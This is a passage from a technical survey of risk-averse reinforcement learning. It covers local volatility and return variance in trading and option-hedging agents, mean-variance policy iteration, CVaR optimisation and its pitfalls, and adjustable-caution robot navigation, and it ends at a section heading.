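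In both of the larger tests by Gimelfarb and colleagues, failure had its own feature. An operator who decided after training that failures were worse than first thought could change that feature's weight and rescore all the old policies at once. This is an advantage when the danger was known in advance and only the estimate of its severity has changed.

The delivery robot's operator, however, declared the crossing dangerous after training, and the reward contains no penalty for it. Suppose the designers had recorded steps at the crossing as a feature with a weight of zero. The operator could then change the weight to $-1$, and the direct route's return would fall to 7, below the detour's 8. This would change only the mean return, because every direct trip spends exactly three steps at the crossing and the return variance would still be zero.

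## Local volatility in trading agents

That charge leaves the direct route's return variance at zero, but it makes the rewards within a trip unequal, because seven steps now give a reward of 1 and three give 0. Local volatility, the variance of a single step's reward, reflects that difference. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues proposed it as a risk measure for trading in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019). They argue that return variance suits an investor who looks only at year-end profit, but most investments are reviewed far more often, so the daily profit has to stay steady. A similar measure for tasks without discounting, the long-run variance, goes back at least to work by Filar and colleagues in 1989, according to *A unified algorithm framework for mean-variance optimization in discounted Markov decision processes* (2022).

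### From a single step to the whole return

Suppose someone picks a step at random, in proportion to the occupancy, and reads off its reward $R$. Local volatility is the mean of the squared reward minus the square of the mean reward:

$$\nu^2(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R^2 \mid s,a\big] - m(\pi)^2, \qquad m(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a) = (1-\gamma)J(\pi).$$

For the delivery robot, with its original rewards, this gives the following.

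| Route | Mean reward per step | Mean squared reward | Local volatility | Return variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Gamble | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | 36 |

The detour has the highest local volatility, although its return is 8 on every trip. Its mean return is also lower than the gamble's, so an agent that penalises local volatility prefers the gamble to the detour at every penalty weight. An agent that penalises return variance switches to the detour once the weight exceeds 2/36, or about 0.056.

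Local volatility nevertheless puts a ceiling on return variance. The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the return differs from its mean by $\sum_t \gamma^t (R_{t+1} - m)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t (R_{t+1}-m)\Big)^2\Big] \le \Big(\sum_t\gamma^t\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t (R_{t+1}-m)^2\Big] = \frac{\nu^2(\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

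For ten undiscounted steps, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ becomes $10^2$. The gamble's return variance equals the bound, $100 \times 0.36 = 36$. This happens only when the reward differs from the mean by the same amount at every step of an episode, and a gamble trip pays either 1.2 at every step or $-0.8$ at every step. On the detour, the high and low steps cancel, so the return variance is 0, although the bound is 64. Over long horizons the bound can be very loose. If $\gamma = 0.999$ and the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the return variance is about 500 times the local volatility, while the bound is a million times the local volatility.

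The gamble also shows that "volatility" is a slightly misleading name. The measure compares each reward with the overall mean, not with the previous reward, so a gamble trip counts as volatile even though nothing fluctuates during it.

Bisi and colleagues give an example in which only local volatility distinguishes two policies. Each policy alternates between a loss and a gain that cancel after discounting, with swings of about 1 for one policy and about 10 for the other. Everything is deterministic, so both returns have zero variance, but the local volatilities differ by a factor of 100. If the policy with the larger swings earns even slightly more, an agent that penalises return variance always chooses it, while an agent that penalises local volatility may accept the slightly lower return.

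### Training an agent on the S&P 500

Return variance is hard to optimise partly because it depends on how rewards at different times vary together. Local volatility has no such terms. With $m$ fixed, the squared deviation $(R-m)^2$ behaves like another reward, and its expected discounted total satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation:

$$X^\pi(s,a) = (r(s,a)-m)^2 + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[X^\pi(s',a')\big].$$

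Changing the policy also changes $m$, but the change in $m$ has no first-order effect on the volatility, because its term in the derivative is proportional to the mean of $R-m$, which is zero.

The resulting algorithm, which Bisi and colleagues call VOLA-PG, runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates $m$ from them, and replaces each reward $R$ with $R - c(R-m)^2$. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make actions more likely when high modified rewards follow them, and repeats the process with a new batch. Using the same episodes to estimate $m$ and the deviations from it introduces a bias, which is smaller with larger batches.

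Their other algorithm, trust region volatility optimisation (TRVO), also limits how far the policy can move in one update. The objective is $\eta = m - c\,\nu^2$, where $m$ is the mean reward per step. (Using $m$ instead of the return only rescales $c$.) When the policy changes, the average squared deviation from the old mean exceeds the new volatility by $(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{old}})^2$, so using the old mean underestimates the new $\eta$, which is the safe direction. TRVO also estimates the new policy's results from states that the old policy visited. To cover the resulting error, it subtracts a multiple of the largest KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. An update that raises this penalised estimate cannot lower $\eta$. The guarantee holds only for the exact algorithm, because the practical version makes the same approximations as trust region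 policy optimisation (TRPO), the risk-neutral method on which it builds.

In the first of two tests, an agent divided money between a liquid asset that grew by 0.1% a step and a non-liquid asset that matured after four steps. The non-liquid asset's growth factor switched between 1.1 and 2 with probability 0.1, and it had a 5% risk of default. The agent could buy up to ten units at each of 50 steps, and its reward was the change in its liquid wealth. VOLA-PG achieved lower local volatility for a given return than an algorithm trained to reduce return variance. The two did almost equally well on return variance, so local volatility was a good proxy for it in this task.

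The other test used daily prices of the S&P 500 share index from the 1980s to 2019. In each 50-day episode, the agent could bet on a rise, bet on a fall or stay out, and it paid a fee of 0.007% whenever it changed position by one unit. Its inputs were the last ten days' price changes, its previous position and how much of the episode remained. At a given level of volatility, TRVO earned more than a baseline that applied an exponential utility to each day's reward. The baseline also became unstable at high risk aversion. VOLA-PG did worse than TRVO after the same number of training rounds because it had not yet converged. Bisi and colleagues left tests on data from outside the training distribution to future work, so the experiment compares training methods but provides little evidence about whether the agent would have made money.

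### Hedging an option

*Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Vittori, Trapletti and Restelli, 2020), a follow-up with two of the same researchers, has a clearer benchmark, the delta hedge. The researchers trained TRVO agents to protect the owner of a call option, which gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a later date. The option's delta is the ratio of the change in its value to a small change in the share price, so selling delta shares cancels the effect of such a change. In the standard Black–Scholes model, where trading is continuous and free, this hedge leaves no profit or loss at any moment. Real traders pay for each adjustment and take on some risk when they skip one.

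The simulated share started at 100 with a volatility of 20% a year, and the agent could adjust its hedge five times a day for 60 days. The reward at each step was the change in the option's value, minus the change in the value of the shares sold, minus trading costs. Without costs, the agent learned to reproduce the delta hedge. With costs, the delta hedge's trading costs averaged 0.286, about 9% of the option's price of 3.24. The agents spent less because they traded later and in smaller amounts. When delta jumped, an agent waited in case it came back, and traded only if delta moved outside a range the researchers call a comfort zone. The zone was wide at low risk aversion and almost vanished at high risk aversion.

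With a penalty weight of 2, the agent did better than the delta hedge in 81% of 2,000 new scenarios. At the fifth percentile, it did worse by 0.09. Vittori and colleagues also tested the agents, without retraining, on other strikes, a more volatile market, and a portfolio of options with strikes from 90 to 110. The figures below are differences from the delta hedge. "Spread" is the standard deviation of total profit over the option's life, so it reflects return variance, which the agents were not directly trained to reduce.

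| Test | Profit, weight 2 | Spread, weight 2 | Profit, weight 5 | Spread, weight 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | +0.14 | +0.03 | +0.08 | −0.01 |
| Strike 105 | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| Strike 95 | +0.12 | +0.03 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Volatility of 30% | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.02 |
| Portfolio | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.06 | +0.02 |

Vittori and colleagues take these results as proof of robustness. The profits support that claim, since every agent earned more than the delta hedge in every test, but the evidence on risk is weaker. In the tests on the more volatile market and on the portfolio, none of the 13 penalty weights they tried reduced the spread to the delta hedge's level, so an option trader who mainly wanted safety would have had no reason to switch from the delta hedge.

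The policies carry over to other options largely because each agent receives the option's current price and delta, which capture most of the differences between contracts. Options with different expiry dates were harder, and early attempts to train one agent on a mixture of them went badly. When the researchers quadrupled trading costs, the costs became the main source of variation in results, so trading less reduced both the costs and the variation. All the experiments used a simulated market with constant volatility.

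### Why small improvements can stop too early

Local volatility subtracts the square of the mean, so it is concave in the occupancy. A mixture of two policies is therefore at least as volatile as the weighted average of their volatilities. If the agent follows one policy for a share $x$ of its trips and another for the rest, the mixture's volatility exceeds that average by $x(1-x)(m_1-m_2)^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two policies' means. If the agent flips a fair coin to choose between the direct route and the detour, the average is 0.32 and the extra term is 0.01.

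Subtracting a concave penalty from a linear return gives a convex objective, and a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. Some deterministic policy is therefore always optimal for the penalised problem. However, the objective may have local maxima at many corners, and an agent that improves in small steps stops at whichever one it reaches.

Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2020), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to use ordinary algorithms on this objective. The obstacle is that the modified reward contains $m$, which changes with the policy, whereas standard methods need a fixed reward. They use the identity $m^2 = \max_y (2ym - y^2)$ to replace $m$ with a separate number $y$. For a fixed $y$, the modified reward is

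$$\hat r = r - c\,r^2 + 2c\,y\,r,$$

which is the same, up to a constant, as penalising squared distance from the target $y$. The method alternates between setting $y$ to the current policy's mean reward and training a policy on $\hat r$ with any standard algorithm. Each half of the cycle maximises the same objective over one variable, so the result never gets worse.

It can still stop at a suboptimal policy. In the earlier example, the two routes give rewards of 1 and 0 on every step. Suppose $c$ is above 1. An agent that starts on the worse route sets $y=0$, which gives the better route a modified reward of $1-c$. This is negative, so the agent stays on the worse route. With $y=1$, the better route's modified reward would have been $1+c$, and the agent would have switched.

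This suggests searching over $y$ as well. *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) does so for undiscounted tasks that run indefinitely, and proves that the search reaches the global optimum after finitely many rounds. Fixing $y$ leaves an ordinary MDP, so the only extra choice is $y$ itself. Local volatility is thus much easier to optimize than return variance, for which even deciding whether a suitable policy exists is NP-hard. The same search works for return variance in favourable cases. In a portfolio problem in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, five starting values from 2 to 20 all led to the optimum at 10.1.

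The 2020 work on caution by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang) also alternates, but between two whole distributions. One is the occupancy $d$, and the other is a copy $u$ that need not obey the flow conditions. They replace the volatility with

$$\rho(d,u) = \Big(\sum d\,r\Big)^2 - 2\Big(\sum u\,r\Big)\Big(\sum d\,r\Big) + \sum u\,\mathbb{E}[R^2],$$

which equals the local volatility when $u=d$, and add a penalty of weight $M$ on the squared distance between the two. With $d$ fixed, the best $u$ has a closed formula. With $u$ fixed, the problem in $d$ is convex, and their sampling algorithm can solve it. The two steps together reach an approximately stationary point of this substitute problem, which resembles the original more closely when $M$ is large. A large $M$ also requires more samples.

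The paper tests the method on a ten-by-ten grid with two routes to the goal, one of which passes squares with strongly negative rewards. The risk-neutral agent went near those squares, while the cautious agent avoided them and still reached the goal. Over 100 simulated trips, the two agents had similar mean returns, but the cautious agent's discounted return varied less. The paper refers only to "variance", but the method penalized per-step variance, and the lower return variance was a by-product. The bad squares lowered the reward, so they affected the penalty. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single maze.

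Zhang, Liu and Whiteson tested their method more widely, on eight simulated robot tasks with random noise in every action. They combined it with TD3, a standard risk-neutral algorithm, and trained for a million steps in each of ten runs. Three older methods that directly penalise return variance learned almost nothing, except that one got a reasonable result on one task. The researchers suspect that the squared return in two of these methods made the training signal too noisy. The new method scored higher than plain TD3 on six tasks and TRVO on seven, measured by mean return minus return variance.

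That score heavily favours low variance, because variance grows with the square of the reward. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the method cut the variance by 98% but also cut the mean return by 44%. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it cut the variance by 71% and the mean return by only 3%, a trade-off most people would accept more readily.

### When swings are harmful

Swings in reward within an episode matter when someone may have to stop before the end. Vittori and colleagues chose local volatility because a trader experiences only one scenario, and a large interim loss may force a sale before the strategy can recover. Local volatility can also reflect motor wear or passenger discomfort from hard braking, but only if the reward falls when they occur.

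Local volatility is an incomplete measure of risk even for a trader, because it does not account for the order of gains and losses. Suppose an account gains 1 on five days and loses 1 on five others. If gains and losses alternate, its largest fall from an earlier peak, or drawdown, is 1. If the five gains come first, the drawdown is 5. Without discounting, the local volatility is 1 in both cases. A trader with a drawdown limit would need a measure that depends on the running total.

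Other swings are harmless, as on the detour, and some come only from when the operator credits the reward. If the operator credits the direct route with 10 on arrival and nothing before, the local volatility rises from 0 to 9, although the robot does the same thing. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that adding a constant to the reward of one particular step changes the per-step variance, even though it leaves return variance unchanged and should not change which policy a risk-averse agent prefers.

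The same paper argues that the modified reward can also hinder learning. Early in training, the mean reward $y$ is often negative. With $y=-1$ and $c=0.1$, a step that reaches a goal worth 10 has a modified reward of $10 - 10 - 2 = -2$, while an ordinary step with a reward of $-1$ has a modified reward of $-0.9$. The agent then has less reason to head for the goal, even if going there involves no risk.

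Making the treatment of volatility depend on time does not remove all odd behaviour. In a grid test in *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents with moderate risk aversion still took a narrow corridor between dangerous squares, then made a couple of waiting moves just before the goal, which slightly delayed the reward of 35. The paper describes this as less satisfactory than the behaviour at low and high risk aversion.

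### A reward redefined after training

Local volatility depends on the reward, so a policy that was steady under an old reward may be unsteady under a new one. If the dynamics stay the same, the policy's old occupancy is enough to calculate its new volatility. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\phi^\top w$, the new volatility is $w^\top C w$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the features on a single step drawn from the occupancy. This makes local volatility a convenient risk to specify at deployment, which is one of the uses Chehade and colleagues intend.

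A penalty of 1 for each step at the crossing lowers the direct route's mean reward to 0.7 and raises its volatility from 0 to $0.7 - 0.49 = 0.21$. The other routes avoid the crossing, so their scores do not change. A bonus of 1 for each step there would also have raised the volatility to 0.21, because the measure does not depend on whether the crossing's reward is higher or lower than the rest.

Suppose the gamble is closed and the agent maximises return minus $c$ times local volatility. The charge makes the direct route's return one point lower than the detour's, so at low $c$ the agent takes the detour, as the operator intended. Once $c$ exceeds $1/0.43$, or about 2.3, the penalty for the detour's extra volatility outweighs its higher return, and the more cautious agent drives through the crossing.

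## CVaR in robots whose degree of caution can be adjusted

CVaR does not have this problem. It averages the return over the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR equals the expected return. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, only the worst possible return matters. With the charge for the crossing in place, every direct trip returns 7 and every detour returns 8, so the detour has the higher CVaR at every $\alpha$. A higher CVaR is better, so the agent maximises it or keeps it above a floor.

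With the original rewards, the three delivery routes score as follows.

| Route | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 20% | CVaR at 50% | CVaR at 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gamble | −8 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The worst tenth of gamble trips are the bad ones. The worst fifth is half bad trips and half good ones, so its mean is halfway between −8 and 12. For $\alpha \ge 0.1$, the gamble's CVaR is $12 - 2/\alpha$, which exceeds the detour's when $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

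The same owner may want different CVaR levels in different places. Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, point out that a robot careful enough not to scare pedestrians may be too careful to go through a narrow passage. They therefore trained a robot that takes the level as an input, so an operator can change it without retraining. However, CVaR is harder to optimise than its definition suggests, which affects what this input controls.

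### The optimisation formula

Calculating CVaR from the definition means finding the worst episodes first. A formula associated with R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev, whose 2000 paper Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, cite as the source of CVaR, turns this into a maximisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_z \Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z-G)_+\big]\Big),$$

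where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The number $z$ acts as a target. Raising it by a small amount adds that amount to the first term, but increases the shortfall in every episode that returns less than $z$. The increase is worthwhile until the share of such episodes reaches $\alpha$. The best $z$ is therefore the $\alpha$-quantile, the return that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. For the gamble at 20%, the best target is 12. One trip in ten falls short by 20, so the mean shortfall is 2, and the formula gives $12 - 2/0.2 = 2$.

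*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) also gives an equivalent form, in which CVaR is the lowest mean return that can result from changing the probabilities of the outcomes, if no probability may grow to more than $1/\alpha$ times its original value. For the gamble at 20%, the probability of a bad trip can rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which again gives a mean of 2. A policy with a high CVaR therefore still does reasonably well if bad outcomes turn out to be somewhat more common than in training. Choi and colleagues give this as a reason to use such measures in robots. The protection does not cover outcomes that had a probability of 0 in training, because multiplying 0 by $1/\alpha$ still gives 0.

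### Keeping track of the total so far

A static risk measure applies once, to the return of the whole episode. Ordinary dynamic programming fails for static CVaR, as it does for return variance, but the formula turns the problem into one that dynamic programming can solve. Once $z$ is fixed, the agent only has to minimise the expected value of the shortfall $(z-G)_+$, which depends only on the return. If the state includes the running total of rewards, this is an ordinary MDP with a single reward at the end. The designer solves it for each $z$ and keeps the best result.

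Hau and colleagues credit this approach to several earlier works, among them one by Bäuerle and Ott (2011). With discounting, the agent must also know how much the next reward will count. In Moghimi and Ku (2025), *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, the two extra variables are the discounted total so far, $Y$, and the current discount, $C$. After a reward $R$, Moghimi and Ku update them by

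$$Y \leftarrow Y + C R, \qquad C \leftarrow \gamma C,$$

starting from $Y = 0$ and $C = 1$.

Many researchers have considered the method inefficient because the running total can take a continuous range of values even when the original MDP has only a few states. The method needs less computation with neural networks, since the total is just one more input. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a similar approach for a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, giving its policy a cost budget along with its sensor readings.

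### A plan the agent would rather abandon

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. Heads pays 0 and ends the game. After tails, the agent chooses between a sure 10 and a gamble that pays 25 or 1 with equal probability. Its objective is half the mean return plus half the CVaR at 50%.

| When the agent chooses | Choice after tails | Mean | CVaR at 50% | Objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the toss | Sure 10 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
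| Before the toss | Gamble | 6.5 | 0 | 3.25 |
| After tails | Sure 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After tails | Gamble | 13 | 1 | 7 |

Before the toss, the agent prefers the gamble. The worst half of episodes are those where the coin lands heads, so the CVaR is 0 whatever the agent does after tails, and only the mean separates the two choices. Once the coin has landed tails, the gamble pays 1 in the worst half of the remaining outcomes, so the agent prefers the sure 10. These preferences are time inconsistent, because the sure 10 is at least as good after either result of the toss but is the worse plan beforehand.

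An agent can stick to its plan by keeping the target $z$ it calculated at the start. In this example $z$ can be 0. No return is below 0, so after tails only the mean matters and the agent gambles. An agent that recalculates its objective in each state takes the sure 10 and scores 2.5 on the original objective instead of 3.25. It isn't obvious which agent to prefer. A company with a thousand robots may care about the distribution over all trips, while a passenger who has just seen tails may care only about the rest of this trip.

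Moghimi and Ku note that under a static measure, an agent's caution depends on what has happened so far, and that the agent becomes more careful after good luck, to respect the overall bound. This happens when a bad finish could still bring the total below $z$. In the coin game, nothing that happens after tails can bring the total below $z$.

Another option is to apply the risk measure at every step to the risk-adjusted value of the next step. This nested version is time-consistent, but it can be very pessimistic. Suppose an agent gets 0 or 1 from each of two fair coin tosses. The 50% CVaR of the total is 0.5. The nested version at the same level gives 0, as though both tosses always gave 0.

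### A shortcut that gives the wrong answer

Because the running total is awkward to handle, many researchers have tracked the risk level instead, which always stays between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy this works. If the agent reaches state $s$ with probability $p_s$, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{\zeta} \sum_s \zeta_s\, \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\zeta_s/p_s}(G \mid s),$$

where $\zeta$ is a probability distribution over states with $\alpha\zeta_s \le p_s$. It is the reweighting from before, carried out one step at a time: an imaginary adversary makes the bad states more likely, and the level in each state changes accordingly.

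In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a method that uses the same equation to look for the best policy. It finds the best action for each state and level, then lets the adversary choose $\zeta$. Hau and colleagues show that this can give the wrong answer however finely the levels are divided, because the agent's action may depend on the adversary's choice, whereas a real agent has to commit to a policy first.

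In their counterexample, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state gives a return of 10. In the first, the agent can accept 0 or take a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 with probability 0.6. Accepting 0 gives a CVaR of 0 and gambling gives −14, so the best possible value is 0. The method gives 4 because the adversary puts a weight of 0.6 on the first state, where the level also becomes 0.6. At that level the gamble's CVaR is $(0.4 \times -50 + 0.2 \times 100)/0.6 = 0$, the same as for accepting 0, and the total is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$. Since the two actions are tied at that level, an agent that followed the calculation could choose the gamble and end up with a CVaR of −14.

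Hau and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers missed the error because the equation is correct for evaluating policies. The error undermines the optimality claims of several published algorithms and affects work that used them to plan the motion of automated vehicles. Methods that track the running total are unaffected, since they maximise over both the policy and $z$, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter.

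### When training ignores success

A simpler approach is to run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction $\alpha$ of them, and adjust the policy to do better in those. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found that this can prevent the agent from learning a safe strategy it has already tried.

In the maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses 1 point per step, up to 32. The short path passes through a zone where, one time in five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short path has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of trips along it, the guard takes about 76 points on average, so the long path has the better CVaR at 5%.

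During training with the standard method, the agent took the long path in up to half the episodes of a batch. None of these episodes fell into the worst 5%, so the algorithm never learned from them. In most batches, the agent wandered about in all of the worst episodes, met no guard, missed the target and scored −32. The training signal depends on how far each of the worst returns lies below the $\alpha$-quantile. When all of these returns equal the quantile, the signal is zero and the policy stops changing.

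Greenberg and colleagues prove that the agent is unlikely to escape by chance. If the worst share $\beta$ of its episodes all have the same return, and $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the probability of escaping within $n$ batches of $N$ episodes is at most $n e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\beta = 0.25$ and batches of 400 episodes, this probability is below one in ten million even after a million batches.

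Their remedy has two parts. Training starts at $\alpha = 1$ and gradually lowers the level, so the agent learns from its successes first. Used alone, this schedule led the agent to the short path because the agent was not cautious enough early in training. The researchers also made difficult conditions more common in training, such as mazes with an expensive guard, and corrected for the change when they calculated the updates. With both parts, the agent learned the long path. In a driving game where a car follows an erratic leader, the method reduced the CVaR cost at 1% by 28% compared with the baselines. The standard CVaR method did worse in this game than an agent trained only on the mean, even when judged by CVaR. The remedy requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but much harder on a street.

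### A robot with a dial

Choi and colleagues used distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole distribution of the return instead of just its mean. Their network takes a state, an action and a fraction $\tau$, and estimates the $\tau$-quantile of the return. They trained it with an asymmetric error, which for the 10% quantile penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. The estimate therefore settles where about a tenth of the returns lie below it. The CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average of the estimated quantiles for $\tau$ between 0 and $\alpha$.

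Earlier algorithms of this kind learned a policy for one CVaR level $\alpha$ at a time. Choi and colleagues made $\alpha$ (which they call $\beta$) an extra input to both the network that estimates returns and the one that chooses actions. They used one randomly drawn level throughout each training episode. When the networks later learned from stored experience, each item received a new random level, so the robot could learn about many degrees of caution from a single drive. This resampling worked better than reusing the original level.

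The simulated robot followed a series of waypoints past obstacles. It earned reward for moving towards the next waypoint, plus 10 for reaching the goal, and lost 0.02 per step and 10 per collision. The researchers trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and tested it in 50 new environments, with ten episodes in each. They restricted the robot's sensors in two ways. In the narrow setting, it could sense only a little under 90 degrees ahead, and in the sparse setting, it received only every tenth of the 180 distance readings around it. The table gives average collisions and reward per episode.

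| Agent | Collisions, narrow | Reward, narrow | Collisions, sparse | Reward, sparse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjustable, set to 0.25 | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |
| Adjustable, set to 0.5 | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| Adjustable, set to 0.75 | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| Adjustable, set to 1 | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| Trained only for 0.25 | 1.05 | 432 | 0.76 | 417 |
| Trained only for 0.75 | 0.72 | 300 | 0.63 | 515 |
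| Risk-neutral, collision penalty doubled | 1.58 | 488 | 0.81 | 506 |
| Risk-neutral | 1.76 | 477 | 1.62 | 492 |

In the sparse setting, lowering the CVaR level from 1 to 0.25 removed about two thirds of the collisions and reduced the reward by 3%. In the narrow setting, the same change removed about 40% of the collisions and reduced the reward by 12%. Most of that loss in reward came in the last step, from 0.5 to 0.25, which did not reduce collisions any further.

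Caution explains only part of the advantage over the ordinary risk-neutral agent. When set to 1, the adjustable agent is also risk-neutral, yet it still had far fewer collisions than the ordinary agent. The rest must come from other features of the method, such as learning the full distribution or training on many levels at once. The table also appears to rest on one training run per agent, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

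The researchers then put the agents on a real robot with four depth cameras and sent it along a 53.7-metre course in an office, once in each direction. The adjustable agent finished in 107 and 114 seconds without a collision when set to 0.25, and in 112 and 109 seconds with one collision when set to 0.75. The risk-neutral agent collided five times in its two runs. An agent trained only for 0.25 had no collisions but was slow, at 141 and 128 seconds. One trained only for 0.75 also had no collisions and took 104 and 114 seconds. Two runs per setting are too few to rank the cautious agents, but they show that a policy trained in simulation can respond to the caution setting on real hardware.

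Setting the CVaR level to 0.25 makes the robot more careful, but it doesn't necessarily maximise the mean return over the worst quarter of trips. The robot applies CVaR afresh in every state to the return from there on, like the agent in the coin game that takes the sure 10. Moghimi and Ku, citing earlier work by Lim and Malik, warn that this practice need not optimise either the static or the nested measure. That may not matter much to an operator who adjusts the level until the robot behaves acceptably, but it would matter to an insurer who wanted a guarantee about the worst trips.

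### Robots that choose their own level

Later researchers have mostly tried to spare the operator from choosing the level of caution. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained a family of walking policies for a four-legged robot, each with its own level of caution. Every policy maximised its expected return while keeping its CVaR above a floor, which rose as the policy improved. They constrained CVaR rather than maximising it because agents that maximise it directly learn little from good episodes, much as Greenberg and colleagues had found.

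Zeng and Dixit trained the policies on simulated flat ground. At deployment, the robot tries each policy, then repeatedly chooses the one with the highest sum of average return and an allowance for uncertainty. The allowance shrinks as evidence accumulates, so the robot gradually settles on one policy. Zeng and Dixit tested the policies in eight unfamiliar simulated settings, with changes such as different terrain and noisier sensors, and on a Unitree Go2 robot on terrain new to it. They report nearly twice the mean and tail performance of the baselines in unfamiliar settings, and say the selection method found the best policy within two minutes.

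The selection rule uses only the average return on the new terrain, so it finds the degree of caution that performs best there, which may not be the degree the owner wants. The robot also has to try the bolder policies at least once to learn that they make it fall, so the method suits places where a fall does little damage.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, object to using a single CVaR level $\alpha$. Some navigation systems lower $\alpha$ as obstacles get closer, but someone has to write the rule, and the sensors may miss the danger, as with a water current. Training usually keeps the level fixed for a whole episode, so the agent gets little practice at changing it midway. CVaR also ignores every quantile above $\alpha$.

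Their agent gives each quantile its own weight. During training it draws random weights at each decision, and these become more equal as training proceeds. At deployment it considers a set of weightings and chooses the action with the best score under the least favourable one. In simulations, including one of a boat among obstacles and hidden vortices, the agent collided less and reached the goal more often. However, because the weights become more equal during training, the network learns to predict returns for an agent that will act in a nearly risk-neutral way from the next step on. A cautious robot that relies on these predictions underestimates how careful it will be later. Choi and colleagues avoid this mismatch by giving the risk level to the network that predicts the returns as an input.

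A conservative fixed risk level can make a robot overly cautious in a dense crowd, so *DiffCVaR* (2026) has the policy learn the risk level and a safety margin along with the robot's movements. A separate layer then corrects any movement that breaks the resulting CVaR limit.

### Weighting the whole distribution

Weights on quantiles have a longer history. A spectral risk measure, which Acerbi introduced in 2002, is a weighted average of all the quantiles $F^{-1}(u)$ of the return:

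$$\mathrm{SRM}_\phi(G) = \int_0^1 F^{-1}(u)\,\phi(u)\,du.$$

The weights $\phi(u)$ add up to 1 and never increase with $u$, so a worse outcome never counts for less than a better one. CVaR gives a weight of $1/\alpha$ to quantiles up to $\alpha$ and none to the rest. The objective in the coin game also has this form, with a weight of 1.5 on the lower half of the quantiles and 0.5 on the upper half. After tails, the gamble on 1 and 25 scores $0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 25 = 7$, as before.

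Besides CVaR, Choi and colleagues tested a "power-law" measure, which gives every quantile some weight and the worst ones the most. At its best setting, the agent trained with this measure had the fewest collisions in both sensor conditions, 0.48 and 0.17. It also earned over 500 in reward in the narrow condition, more than the CVaR agent at any level, but the CVaR agent earned more in the sparse condition. These results fit the concern about ignoring success, though one experiment can't establish that as the cause.

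Moghimi and Ku optimise static spectral measures, which apply to the return over the whole episode. Any spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs at different levels, so it has a formula similar to CVaR's, with a concave function $h$ of the return in place of the single target $z$. Their algorithm fixes $h$ and trains a policy to maximise the expected value of $h(G)$, using the running total and the discount as extra inputs. It then recalculates $h$ from the quantiles of the new policy's returns, and repeats. An earlier method, *Beyond CVaR* (2025), did this by learning action values. The newer one trains a separate policy network, so it can handle continuous actions such as steering. It can also learn entirely from recorded data. They prove convergence for finite problems and report better results than existing risk-sensitive methods in a range of tests. In one test, each step over the speed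 limit carried a 10% chance of losing 70 points.

### Changing the level while the agent keeps learning

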